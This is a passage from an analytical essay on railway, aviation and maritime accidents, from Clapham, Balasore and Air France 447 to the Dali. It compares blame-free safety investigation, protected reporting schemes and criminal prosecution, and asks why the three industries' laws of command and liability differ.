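Wrong-side failures at Oxted in 1985 and Queenstown Road in June 1988 had been warnings. After Oxted, managers set up a team to test new work and train other testers, but in nearly two years it trained nobody. Between 1985 and 1988 there were 25 wrong-side failures in which checking or testing was inadequate, and 15 of them were in British Rail's Southern Region, which included Clapham Junction. Senior managers looked at the total number of failures, which was falling, and missed this pattern.

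The inquiry criticised 11 employees by name, from the technician to the region's head of signalling. It also described failures in recruitment, reorganisation and project control that were no single person's fault, and held British Rail collectively responsible for the technician's bad working habits. A court later fined British Rail £250,000 under health and safety law, and prosecutors charged none of the staff. An inquiry can therefore name an individual's mistake without treating it as a sufficient explanation.

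Automatic train protection would not have prevented the collision, because it relies on the signalling and would have repeated the false "proceed". Hidden still wanted it on the busiest lines by about 1997, to stop drivers from passing red signals. Britain later chose a cheaper system and finished installing it in 2003.

In August 2017 one train hit another at London Waterloo after staff had added wiring without the required safeguards. In *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch noted similarities with Clapham and was concerned that the industry might be forgetting what it had learned about wiring.

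### The Cambrian line: speed limits that disappeared

Two months after the Waterloo collision, a software fault caused a wrong-side failure on the Cambrian lines in Wales, which adopted ETCS as a British pilot scheme in 2011. The lines have no lineside signals. A control centre sends movement authorities and speed limits by radio to on-board equipment, which displays them on a screen and enforces them.

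According to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the computer that issues authorities restarted itself late on 19 October 2017. It was designed to restart when it detected a conflict between authorities, and it restarted 10 to 12 times a year for various reasons. Up to this point the system had failed safe, since no train received an authority until staff had allowed normal working to resume.

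After a restart, a second computer should have reloaded seven temporary speed limits. It sent none of them, probably because its database was corrupted. The next morning, the fourth train of the day passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. The limit was meant to give people at a level crossing enough time to see a train coming, and at 80 km/h they had less than two-fifths of that time. The driver reported a fault with the display, and there was no accident. The drivers of three earlier trains had used the affected line without reporting anything, although railway rules required them to know the temporary limits from a weekly notice.

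The system required a train without a movement authority to stop, but allowed a train without a temporary speed limit to run at the line's normal speed. Losing the speed limit data therefore removed a protection instead of stopping traffic.

The designers knew that someone had to check the reloaded limits independently, and gave this task to the signallers. After each restart, the signallers compared the limits on their screen with a printed list, then clicked a button to let trains run. But the part of the software that had failed also updated that screen and controlled the button, so the screen still displayed the old limits as active and the button still worked. The only error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and the signallers' training did not cover it. This was a capability gap because the signallers were responsible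 for a check they had no means of carrying out.

Several organisations shared responsibility for that design. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi, had not clearly specified how the software would ensure that the display was correct. It based much of its safety case, the documented argument that the system was safe, on a French high-speed project still in development. The French project later switched to memory that kept the limits during a restart. The supplier could have changed the Cambrian system too, but considered the signallers' check sufficient.

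Network Rail, which manages the infrastructure, and an independent safety assessor both reviewed the design documents without noticing the weakness. The European specifications did not address it because they covered the computer that issued movement authorities but not the one that stored the speed limits. Network Rail had accepted the speed-limit computer based on the safety case.

RAIB made no finding of blame because its purpose is to prevent accidents. It recommended that Network Rail improve how it checks safety-critical software and define what it must require of suppliers. RAIB has since recorded that Network Rail reported completing this work. The exact cause of the fault remains uncertain because staff deleted the database and did not save the computer's logs while restoring the service.

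### Balasore: the wrong diagram

On 2 June 2023 the Coromandel Express, a fast passenger train, approached Bahanaga Bazar station near Balasore in eastern India. The signal was green for the main line, but the points were set for a loop line where a goods train was standing. The express hit the goods train, and derailed coaches from the express struck the last two coaches of another passenger train, according to the account given to the Rajya Sabha (2023), the upper house of India's parliament. At least 293 people died.

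An interlocking depends on circuits that show how the points are set. At Balasore, faulty wiring indicated that the points were set for the main line, so the interlocking allowed a green signal that it should have blocked. Scroll.in's *Faulty signalling, botched repairs led to Odisha train accident* reported that staff had made one wiring error in 2018 and another hours before the collision, while replacing an electric barrier at a level crossing. India's railway minister, Vaishnaw (2023), also attributed the collision to lapses in both pieces of work.

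Federal police arrested three railway signalling staff in July 2023. According to The Wire, prosecutors charged them with culpable homicide not amounting to murder and destruction of evidence. Investigators said the three had used the circuit diagram for one crossing while working on another and had not done the required checks. Vaishnaw (2024), in *Status of Balasore Rail Accident Enquiry Report*, told parliament that the railway had suspended seven officials and taken disciplinary action.

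The safety commissioner's inquiry supports a wider account of responsibility. It found lapses "at multiple levels" in the signalling department, The Wire reported. National Herald's *Balasore train accident* adds that the railway had not supplied an approved diagram for the station, and that nobody had told signalling staff that the points had repeatedly behaved oddly. Sambad English reported that faulty wiring had caused a similar incident in the same railway zone in May 2022, and that, according to the inquiry, corrective action then would have prevented the collision.

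These findings closely resemble Hidden's, but the criminal case at Balasore focused on three people close to the work. If they ignored required checks, they may deserve punishment, but convicting them would not fix the missing diagrams or the failure to heed warnings.

At Clapham and Balasore, the danger arose when people altered the signalling, and on the Cambrian line when a computer restarted it. An independent check should have caught the error each time, but staff omitted it at Clapham and Balasore. On the Cambrian line they carried it out, but it depended on the same faulty software. Fail-safe design therefore needs a separate rule about who may change the system and who must confirm, from independent evidence, that it is safe to use again.

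### Santiago de Compostela: a curve that depended on the driver

On 24 July 2013 a Spanish express approached Santiago de Compostela on a line where the speed limit dropped from 200 km/h to 80 km/h at a sharp curve. The driver was on the phone to the train's conductor shortly before the curve and braked too late. The train entered the curve at 179 km/h and derailed, killing 79 people by the trial court's count.

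A train slowing from 200 to 80 km/h at 0.6 m/s² needs almost 2.2 kilometres, so the driver had to start slowing well before the curve came into view. ETCS could have enforced the slowdown, but its track equipment ended several kilometres before the curve, and the train's onboard ETCS was switched off. The older Spanish system still in use could stop a train at a red signal but did not then enforce the drop to 80 km/h. In 2011 a driving supervisor at Renfe, the train operator, had warned in writing that slowing for the curve depended on the driver alone.

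In July 2024 a court in Santiago convicted the driver and the former head of traffic safety at Adif, the infrastructure manager, of 79 counts of homicide by serious professional negligence, and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. The court held that the Adif official should have ensured that the risk at the curve was assessed, instead of leaving that risk entirely to the driver. Prosecutors had dropped their case against the official at the end of the trial, but the victims' lawyers had continued theirs. Appeals followed in the provincial court of A Coruña.

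The convictions assigned responsibility on both the train side and the track side. The driver had a duty to slow down and the means to do so, so this was not a capability gap like the one on the Cambrian line. But a momentary lapse is foreseeable, and a safety manager can guard against it. Soon after the accident, Adif fitted track devices to enforce the lower speed, which shows that a remedy was available without waiting for ETCS. The case against the official is harder to prove than the one against the driver, because it depends on what a competent manager should have foreseen years earlier.

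### Why unattended trains began on metros

Once equipment can issue and enforce movement authorities, software can also drive the train. Orzechowski notes that Japan and France were the first to do this on metros, in the early 1980s, with lines in Kobe and then Lille. Automatic driving did not require changing the rule that a train needs permission to move.

It was harder to replace the driver's ability to see obstacles. Signalling equipment detects trains, but a train can have a valid movement authority while a car stands on the level crossing ahead. A track circuit does not detect a fallen tree or a person walking on the line. Metros, unlike open main lines, largely keep out these dangers with tunnels, viaducts and fences, and many also have platform-edge doors that open only when a train has stopped.

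Metros are also simpler to organise than main lines. One body often controls the track, trains and staff, so it can reassign the driver's tasks without negotiating with other companies. Its trains usually have similar speeds and brakes. On a main line, freight trains and expresses from several operators may share the track, and a signaller may handle both automated and conventional trains.

Somebody must still do what the driver did when things went wrong. If a fault stops an unattended train in a tunnel, the train is safe from collision but its passengers may be trapped in smoke or heat, so the operator needs controllers who can speak to them and staff who can reach them quickly. The people who design, inspect and maintain the barriers become responsible for keeping people off the track, so a broken platform door becomes as much a safety matter as an inattentive driver.

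## Criminal prosecution and investigation without blame

After the accidents at Balasore and Santiago, prosecutors charged railway staff with crimes. After the speed limits disappeared on the Cambrian line, RAIB described what several organisations had got wrong but blamed none of them. One accident often leads to both a police investigation, which looks for a crime, and a safety investigation, which looks for a way to prevent the next accident. Both need the same wreckage, recordings and witnesses, and a witness who is afraid of the police may tell the safety investigators very little.

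### What the protections cover

A no-blame investigation is an accident inquiry held only to prevent recurrence, separate from court and disciplinary proceedings. Protected reporting lets people report errors and near misses without punishment for what they report. Just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing gross negligence and deliberate violations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an honest mistake by whether a person's conduct was "commensurate with their experience and training".

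Immunity goes further than any of these protections. A state that grants it promises not to punish a person for an act, whatever evidence turns up. The others mostly limit what people may do with a particular piece of information.

Suppose the supervisor in the invented accident had been muting alarms for weeks. If the supervisor admits this to safety investigators, the investigators can explain the muting in their report without naming the supervisor, and the police will not normally get a record of the interview. But the police can still find the muted alarms in the control room's logs and prosecute. If the supervisor had reported the muting to a protected scheme before the collision, the employer could not have used the report to discipline them. Under a just culture policy, the company would also ask why the supervisor muted the alarms. It would probably not punish a supervisor who did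 so because they sounded falsely forty times a night, but it could punish one who did so to watch a film.

### How the law separates investigators from courts

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains ICAO's rules on accident investigation. Paragraph 3.1, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft quotes it, makes preventing accidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and excludes blame and liability. In 1994 ICAO added a rule that the investigation must be separate from any proceedings to apportion blame. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) suggests that different experts run the two processes and coordinate at the accident site. If both need the flight recorder, a court official can carry it to the laboratory, so the court keeps custody while investigators read the data.

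Paragraph 5.12 of ICAO's Annex 13 protects cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information, investigators' opinions and draft reports. A state may release them for purposes other than accident or incident investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation or future ones. ICAO's reason is that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if others can use what they say.

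An English case shows how a court can balance criminal prosecution against investigation without blame. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed during the Shoreham air show and killed 11 people. The police asked the High Court for material held by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The court released cockpit footage but not what the pilot had told investigators, because disclosing his statements would deter others from being frank. The pilot still stood trial for manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

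The European Union's *Regulation 996/2010 on the investigation and prevention of accidents and incidents* also keeps safety investigations separate from judicial proceedings and gives investigators immediate access to the accident site. French investigators have a formal agreement with the courts, which their agency, the BEA, includes in its published collection of rules, *Textes réglementaires* (2020).

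Governments can also interfere with an investigation directly. ICAO reported in March 2026 that, after accidents with suspected links to deliberate attacks, some states had ended investigations early or handed them over entirely to other organisations. Its latest amendment to Annex 13, applicable from 23 November 2028, advises states with a conflict of interest to delegate the investigation or invite observers. It also makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence.

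In the United States, the NTSB investigates accidents in all three industries. Under eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, nobody may use any part of a Board accident report, which contains the probable cause, in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes how a federal court in Washington state applied this bar to strike out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The bar does not cover the investigators' factual reports, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR § 835.2* (2014) allows in litigation, and the underlying statute does not mention criminal trials.

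The companies involved in an accident also take part in the NTSB's inquiry. The manufacturer and operator supply technical knowledge that the Board lacks, but they are also the most likely to be sued, so they have an interest in what the Board concludes. *Sources of Failure*, a chapter in a book on incident reporting, quotes a RAND study that called this an inherent conflict of interest.

Britain has separate accident investigators for aviation (the AAIB), shipping (the MAIB) and rail (RAIB). The AAIB dates from 1915. The government created the MAIB in 1989, after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, and RAIB began work in 2005, after a public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail collision recommended an independent body. Their reports do not all have the same legal protection. The Court of Appeal held in 2014 that a civil court may consider an AAIB report as evidence, but the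 MAIB's regulations make the protected parts of its reports inadmissible in cases about blame unless a court decides otherwise.

At sea, the IMO's Casualty Investigation Code has been binding since 2010. The flag state must ensure an investigation when an accident causes the loss of a ship, a death or severe environmental damage. The investigation may not seek to apportion blame. Investigators who question a seafarer must explain the purpose of the investigation and allow access to legal advice about the risk of self-incrimination. The code's protection for witness statements is only a recommendation, so whether they are protected depends heavily on national law.

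### Who receives a report, and what it protects

Reporting schemes try to collect warnings before something goes wrong and prompts an investigation. The American aviation scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about their approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. ASRS opened in 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were unwilling to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

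The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) applies a similar idea to American railways that choose to join. Of the two British schemes, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service (CIRAS) covers railways and other transport, and the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) covers aviation and shipping.

| Scheme | Who receives the report | What the reporter gains | What the scheme does not protect |
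|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS, air | NASA, which removes names before sharing it | The FAA may not use the report for enforcement, and may waive a fine or licence suspension | Accidents, crimes and deliberate breaches |
| C3RS, rail | NASA, which sends a version without names to a review team of unions, managers and the regulator | The railway and the regulator agree not to punish the reported event | Sabotage, drug or alcohol misuse, and accidents serious enough for compulsory reporting |
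| CIRAS, rail | Independent staff, who ask the company for a response | The employer does not learn who reported | Punishment for anything the employer discovers in another way |
| CHIRP, sea | A charitable trust, which contacts the company only with the reporter's consent | The trust keeps the reporter's identity confidential | Discipline or prosecution based on other evidence |

Suppose an airline pilot selects the wrong autopilot mode and descends below the altitude that the controller assigned. Keeping the pilot's name secret would not help, because the controller's radar has recorded the error. But the pilot can usually avoid a licence suspension by proving that they sent an ASRS report to NASA within ten days. This waiver applies only if the breach was inadvertent and the pilot has not been found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA may still record the violation.

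CIRAS offers confidentiality to a British train driver who reports a signal that is hard to see, but it does not waive punishment. Confidentiality is enough when nobody else knows about the event, but it protects a driver less when the train has recorded an error. Because automated vehicles will record more of what people do, confidentiality will become less useful, but a promise not to punish will keep its value.

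European aviation law requires pilots, engineers, controllers, aircraft designers and others to report significant safety events within 72 hours. Under Articles 15 and 16 of the European Union regulation, authorities and companies may not use the reports to attribute blame, and employers may not penalise staff for what they contain. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that shows a profound failure of professional responsibility.

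The regulation also leaves national criminal law in force, and its preamble preserves victims' right to sue. So a pilot who must file a report has strong protection against an employer but less certain protection against a prosecutor. EU countries can choose to extend the protection to criminal trials. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years, it found more and better reports but difficulties in putting just culture into practice.

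### Air France 447

The loss of Air France 447 in 2009 led to a safety report that concentrated on the crew and, much later, a verdict against Airbus and Air France. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's airspeed. The readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, flying at night in a storm, raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and did not recover from the stall. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the BEA found that the crew had reacted wrongly to the inconsistent readings and lacked thorough training for the problem.

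A parallel judicial inquiry had its own experts, and its conclusions became part of the dispute between Airbus and Air France. At Airbus's request, experts produced a second report in 2014, concluding that the crew had reacted inappropriately. Air France challenged the report, and an appeal court annulled it over a procedural error (Trevidic (2015), in *Crash du Rio-Paris : la justice annule un rapport d'experts défavorable aux pilotes*).

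Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, an appeal court reinstated it in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. The trial judges found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for acquittal, but they appealed so that the case could go through every stage of review, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). At the second trial, they asked for convictions.

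The Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus. It had not provided a cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure in the first seconds, although earlier incidents had shown the need for one. It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure, which the experts said could still have saved the aircraft at 35,000 feet. It had been slow to warn airlines. It had also kept the failure classified as "major", when a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the European regulator to order corrective action. Boeing made a similar misjudgement about MCAS.

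The court found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately, mishandled its crews' reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009, and given pilots no effective guidance in response. It concluded that each fault had contributed indirectly but with certainty to the deaths, and rejected the defence argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

French law made these convictions easier than they would have been in England. In France, a company can be guilty through ordinary negligence, whereas an individual whose fault contributed only indirectly to a death is guilty only if that fault was particularly serious. An English prosecutor would have had to prove a gross breach of duty. The French threshold for convicting companies is therefore much lower than the one just culture would set for punishing staff.

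The finding about crew reports is the most relevant to learning. Nobody had punished the pilots who reported the icing, and their reports helped to show that Air France had reason to act. The finding gives airlines a reason to read reports carefully, but it could also tempt a badly run company to discourage them, because warnings on file are evidence of what managers could have known. The EU rule against using reports to attribute blame has applied only since 2015. It leaves safety and judicial authorities to agree on how to balance their interests, so it is unclear whether a French court could rely on such reports in the same way today.

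The verdict is not final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, arguing that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France is appealing too. No ruling by that court has become public. If it overturns the verdict, a third trial could follow, a lawyer for the families told Reuters, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

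French prosecutors have since won a similar case. On 28 September 2026 a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair 225,000 euros for involuntary manslaughter over an Air Algérie flight that crashed in the Sahel in 2014, killing 116 people (France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026)). Investigators had found that ice in engine sensors led the automatic throttle to limit engine power, while the autopilot kept trying to hold altitude until the aircraft stalled.

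### The *Dali* and the duty to tell the truth

The prosecution over the *Dali* also depends on what people knew before the accident, and on what one of them told the safety investigators afterwards. The loose wire that the NTSB found probably caused only the first of two blackouts within four minutes. The second, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*, happened because the ship was using a flushing pump to supply fuel to two of its four generators. Unlike the proper pumps, the flushing pump did not restart by itself after a blackout. Prosecutors allege that with the proper pumps the *Dali* would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge.

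The indictment, unsealed on 12 May 2026, names two Synergy companies and their technical superintendent ashore, Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair. The charges include conspiracy to defraud the United States, causing the six workers' deaths and failing to report a known hazard to the Coast Guard. Nair and the companies are also charged with obstructing the NTSB's inquiry and making false statements to the Board. Nair had denied to the Board's investigators any knowledge that the ship used the flushing pump in this way. The defendants are presumed innocent, and their trial is due to open on 4 October 2027, according to CBS News' *Criminal trial set for October for operator of ship*.

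The chief engineer, Karthikeyan Deenadayalan, reached an agreement with prosecutors in June 2026 and admitted failing to report the pump arrangement (Husch Blackwell, *Chief Engineer Admits to a Criminal Violation*, 2026). Deenadayalan also accepted that running the ship without a backup fuel supply broke SOLAS (The Maritime Executive, *US Completes Deferred Prosecution Agreement with Dali’s Chief Engineer*). The offence carries up to six years in prison. Under the agreement, Deenadayalan will spend 36 months on probation and avoid prosecution by keeping to its terms (Insurance Journal, *Dali Engineer Reaches Deferred Prosecution Deal Over 2024 Key Bridge Collapse*, 2026). The Baltimore Banner reported that any promise to help the case against Synergy remains sealed.

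The false-statement charges are compatible with no-blame investigation, since investigators cannot prevent accidents if witnesses are free to lie to them. But telling the truth could also have been dangerous, because an engineer who told the NTSB about the pump would have been describing conduct that prosecutors now treat as a crime. The NTSB normally publishes its interview transcripts, and US law bars the use of its reports only in damages suits. The safest legal advice for such an engineer is often to say nothing, which is the least useful answer for investigators.

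The charge of failing to report the pump, by contrast, punishes silence, so it might encourage reporting before an accident, particularly by companies. But an engineer who reports a hazard may delay the ship and anger the employer. A protected reporting scheme can reduce that risk, whereas a legal duty backed by prison adds the threat of punishment for staying silent.

### Seafarers held after an accident

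Deenadayalan was among several crew members who stayed in Baltimore after the collapse under an agreement between Synergy and the Coast Guard, according to The Baltimore Banner. More than two years passed between the collapse and the deal with prosecutors. The IMO and the International Labour Organization adopted guidelines for such cases in 2006, partly in response to the detention of the master of the *Prestige* in Spain. Under the guidelines, port and coastal states should investigate quickly, hold seafarers no longer than necessary and consider alternatives to custody. Seafarers should have legal advice, an interpreter, contact with their consulate, and adequate food, housing and medical care. Shipowners should keep paying wages and must not retaliate against those who cooperate.

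In 2025 the IMO's Legal Committee adopted further guidelines for seafarers detained on suspicion of a crime. Like the earlier guidelines, they are voluntary and leave national criminal law unchanged. The *Dali* case shows why independent legal advice matters, since prosecutors later charged the employer that had arranged the terms of the crew's stay in Baltimore.

The maritime limit on liability may make matters worse for crews. In *What's Behind Human Error?*, an engineer's paper on shipping accidents, Shaw suggests that owners have an incentive to blame seafarers, because evidence that the company's management system was at fault could threaten their liability limit. The risk of losing the limit is small in English courts, which treat it as almost unbreakable, but greater under American law. Shaw also observes that many shipping investigations still end in blame and a new procedure for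 the crew.

### Does prosecution silence people?

Many safety specialists argue that prosecution costs lives because it stops people from reporting errors. The argument runs as follows.

1. Only the people involved know about many errors, because nobody was hurt and nothing else revealed them.
2. Most people will report an error only if they expect that doing so will not harm them.
3. Prosecutions make people expect harm even when they have made honest mistakes, because they cannot tell in advance where a court will draw the line.
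4. Prosecutions therefore deprive the industry of reports and honest testimony.
5. The accidents this information would prevent outnumber those that fear of punishment prevents.

If all this is true, states should rarely prosecute after an accident unless somebody meant to cause harm.

Automation weakens the claim that only the people involved know what happened, since ships under the MASS Code should keep detailed records. But an investigator who learns from a log that someone muted an alarm usually needs to know whether the whole control room considered it useless. The log won't include that, so people have to volunteer it.

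The claim that fear discourages people is plausible, and both ICAO and the European Union relied on it in writing their rules, but it is still an assumption about behaviour, not a measured effect. The effect of prosecutions also needs its own evidence, separate from that on reporting schemes, which a later section examines. Fear also depends on whom the state prosecutes. The French pilots' union SNPL (2026) welcomed the Air France 447 verdict with "satisfaction", which is hard to explain if pilots see every prosecution as a threat.

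The strongest part of the argument is that the line is uncertain. Just culture protects an honest mistake, but different courts judge similar conduct differently, and they judge it after people have died. The Santiago official had the prosecutors' support but was sentenced to prison in the same trial. The EU regulation's preamble recognises the problem of hindsight and discourages countries from prosecuting their aviation authorities' staff for assessments of reports that were reasonable at the time. It gives no similar assurance to airline safety managers, who make the same kind of judgement.

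Nobody can directly calculate whether punishment saves more lives through deterrence than it loses by discouraging people from sharing information, because there is no way to count the accidents that deterrence or shared information prevented. The answer probably differs by offence. Fear of prison is unlikely to stop a pilot from misreading a display, but it may stop a manager from falsifying an inspection record.

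### Gross negligence and the families' claim

Supporters of prosecution reply that gross negligence must stay punishable, which is also a principle of just culture. The *Solong*'s master routinely sailed with the watch alarm off. A rule protecting that would not have encouraged honest reporting, and it would have been unfair to masters who kept theirs on. The two sides disagree about how serious negligence must be before it is punished, and who should decide. If employers decide alone, they can call an inconvenient employee reckless. Courts are more independent, but they see only the cases that ended badly.

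Victims have a separate claim to a verdict. Families can learn from a safety report how a person died, but investigators aren't supposed to decide whether anyone wronged that person. A settlement often leaves that question unanswered. Relatives fought the dismissal of the 737 MAX criminal case for this reason, although Boeing had already accepted liability in civil claims over the Ethiopian crash. Insurance Journal reported that Daniele Lamy, whose son died on Air France 447 and who leads the victims' association, said after the verdict that "justice has absolutely been done".

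Lamy also said that the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. The BEA's report had not formally blamed them, but many readers thought it had because it concentrated on their actions. A no-blame report can therefore damage reputations without giving anyone a chance to answer an accusation. The criminal trial gave the crew's families a fuller account of what the companies had done than a report with a different purpose could have.

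The conviction came almost 17 years after the crash, the fines amounted to a few minutes of each company's revenue, and analysts did not expect the ruling to change how regulators saw the accident. A trial that late can give families an answer, but it is a poor way to correct a fault that may exist on other aircraft. Safety investigators therefore need to publish their findings without waiting for the criminal case.

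Prosecutors could do less to discourage reporting by concentrating on concealment, deliberate violations and companies that ignored warnings. In the invented accident, they could charge a manager who deleted the alarm logs, or a company that knew one person could not watch three ships and changed nothing. They would not charge a supervisor who spent twenty seconds trying to work out which ship the alarm concerned.

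## Why the three bodies of law came out differently

The criminal law that prosecutors use after an accident comes mostly from general national law, so it differs more between countries than between industries. Each industry has its own rules on command, payment and approval. The five main explanations for why these rules differ concern how far ships sail from their owners, who controls the route, how much capital the industry needed, how manufacturers build the vehicles, and who gets hurt.

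It is easy to make any of the five explanations fit just three industries. Comparisons within one industry test them better. Collisions and oil spills, for example, involve the same kinds of ship and owner but follow different rules.

### Distance

A sailing ship could be out of contact for months, so the owner could not help decide whether to throw cargo overboard or put into a foreign port. Arguments among the crew could be fatal in a storm. The law therefore gave one person on board full authority. The US National Academies' *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting* similarly explains that seafarers considered a strict chain of command necessary to keep order when conditions threatened the ship.

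Distance also helps explain why the law protected owners. MacKenzie (2015), a New Zealand judge, says in the lecture *Limitation of Liability as a Risk Allocation Mechanism in Maritime Law* that once a ship had sailed, its owner could do little but wait for news. It seemed unfair to ruin owners for something they could neither prevent nor know about.

That has changed, because an owner can now reach a ship at any hour, anywhere in the world. The master's authority has survived the change, which suggests that distance was not the only reason for it. The International Safety Management Code reaffirmed that authority in the 1990s, when many ships already had satellite links, and the MASS Code preserves it for a master who may work down the corridor from the company's managers. The rule against interfering with the master makes more sense as protection from an owner who can telephone every hour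 than as a way to manage while the owner is out of reach.

Aviation also fits the explanation poorly, because a pilot has final authority even though a flight lasts a few hours and is usually in radio contact. But only the pilot can react within seconds, so the explanation works better if it is based on time instead of distance. Authority would then go to whoever can understand the situation and act soon enough.

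### Control of the path

A train cannot leave its rails, so whoever controls the track can control where it goes. Rail law could therefore make movement depend on permission and hold the railway responsible for the equipment that gives that permission. Nobody owns the open sea, and ships of any country may cross it in any direction, so maritime law had to tell each ship how to behave when it met another.

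The Panama Canal is good evidence for this explanation. It is more like a railway than other waterways are, because one authority controls all of it. Its law of command is also closer to railway law, because the authority's pilots take over navigation from the master.

States can create this control without owning the route, as they have in air traffic. The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that air traffic was more "tightly coupled" before separation rules and narrow lanes became technically feasible. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes others, leaving little time to intervene. Radio, radar and regulation gave controllers something like a railway's power to withhold permission to proceed.

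Shore stations called vessel traffic services already monitor ships in some busy waters and speak to them by radio, which weakens the claim that the open sea made a permission system impossible. The stations normally leave the manoeuvre to the bridge, but states could give them more control near their coasts. On the high seas, where ships have freedom of navigation, states would need an international agreement to do this.

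Withholding permission also works only if the vehicle can wait safely. A train can stand at a signal, and a ship can often slow down or anchor. An airliner has to keep flying and burning fuel while it waits, which is one reason a pilot may depart from a clearance in an emergency.

### Capital

In 1733 an English court held a shipowner liable for the full value of gold bullion that the ship's master had stolen. Shipowners petitioned Parliament, complaining that competitors on the Continent had better protection. Parliament quickly limited an owner's liability for theft by the master or crew to the value of the ship and its freight. Its stated reason, in the preamble MacKenzie quotes, was that merchants were "greatly discouraged from adventuring their fortunes" in ships. Later acts extended the limit, and by 1900 it covered every kind of damage for which the owner was not personally at fault.

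The argument for limiting shipowners' liability is that a country needs ships, ships need investors, and unlimited liability for the acts of a distant crew keeps investors away. The UK Supreme Court still gives this account of the rule's origin in *MSC Mediterranean Shipping Company SA v Conti 11 Container Schiffahrts-GmbH*, where Hamblen (2025) traces limitation to the importance of maritime trade and the need to encourage investment in it.

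Airlines began with a similar bargain. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited most claims to about $8,300 per passenger, and a 1955 protocol doubled that. The United States considered the limit far too low. In 1965 it gave notice that it would leave the convention, but withdrew the notice the next year after airlines flying to and from the country agreed to a limit of $75,000. Japan's airlines gave up their limits in 1992, and the Montreal Convention of 1999 removed the ceiling for death and injury. The 1976 shipping convention, by contrast, raised the shipowner's limit and made it almost impossible to break.

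If liability caps exist to attract capital, they should disappear as an industry matures. Aviation fits that prediction, but shipping does not. Limited companies have long protected investors, and an owner can put each ship into a separate company so that an accident puts only that company's assets at risk. The need to attract capital therefore explains why the shipowner's limit began, but not why it survived. By 1976 its defenders were basing their case mainly on what insurers could cover.

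A shortage of capital does not explain the Prussian railway law of 1838 as easily. Railways also needed investors, yet the law made them liable almost without regard to fault and set no cap. One difference is that a railway cannot move its line to a country with more lenient law, whereas Parliament in 1733 worried about Dutch competition in shipping. International competition may therefore have mattered as much as a shortage of capital. But airlines also compete across borders, and they lost their cap after a government with many passengers and a large market threatened to leave the treaty.

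### How makers build the vehicles

A few companies build hundreds or thousands of airliners to each design, so one approval or repair order can cover a whole fleet. Builders usually make ships singly or in short series for particular trades. The National Academies noted that ships handled differently with each major change in hull design, and that most ships' bridges lacked an unobstructed all-round view. If this explanation is right, aviation could focus on the design and its maker, while shipping needed inspectors to check each vessel and an owner responsible for keeping it safe.

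Regulators grounded every 737 MAX because a single set of decisions about MCAS, its automated flight-control software, affected the whole fleet, whereas the loose wire on the *Dali* was a fault in one ship.

Series production made type certification much more useful, but it cannot have been the only reason for government approval. The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 already provided for certifying aircraft and licensing pilots, according to *Organizing for Reliability*. Many small firms were building aircraft then, and today's few large manufacturers did not yet dominate the market. Aviation was a new industry without established private inspectors, whereas classification societies had been inspecting ships for insurers since the eighteenth century. A government that wanted to approve ship designs itself would have had to displace those societies or work through them.

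### Victims and public pressure

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) contrasts "error-inducing" shipping with "error-avoiding" aviation. This argument is about incentives and organisation, and is separate from the book's best-known theory, that some accidents are inevitable in systems where small failures can combine in unexpected ways and spread too fast for anyone to stop them.

According to the National Academies, Perrow called shipping error-inducing for several reasons. Captains worked under economic pressure, and rigid authority on board suited neither the complexity of the work nor crew members' dependence on one another. The structure of the industry and its insurance also contributed to errors, and ships were hard to regulate nationally or internationally.

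One of Perrow's examples was the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran onto rocks off the Isles of Scilly in 1967. Its experienced captain had taken a shorter route to save about six hours, because missing the high tide at the Welsh port of Milford Haven would have meant waiting five days. When fishing boats delayed a turn, he ordered the helm hard over, but the ship did not respond because the steering was still on automatic. He switched it to manual too late, and the ship spilled about 100,000 tons of oil.

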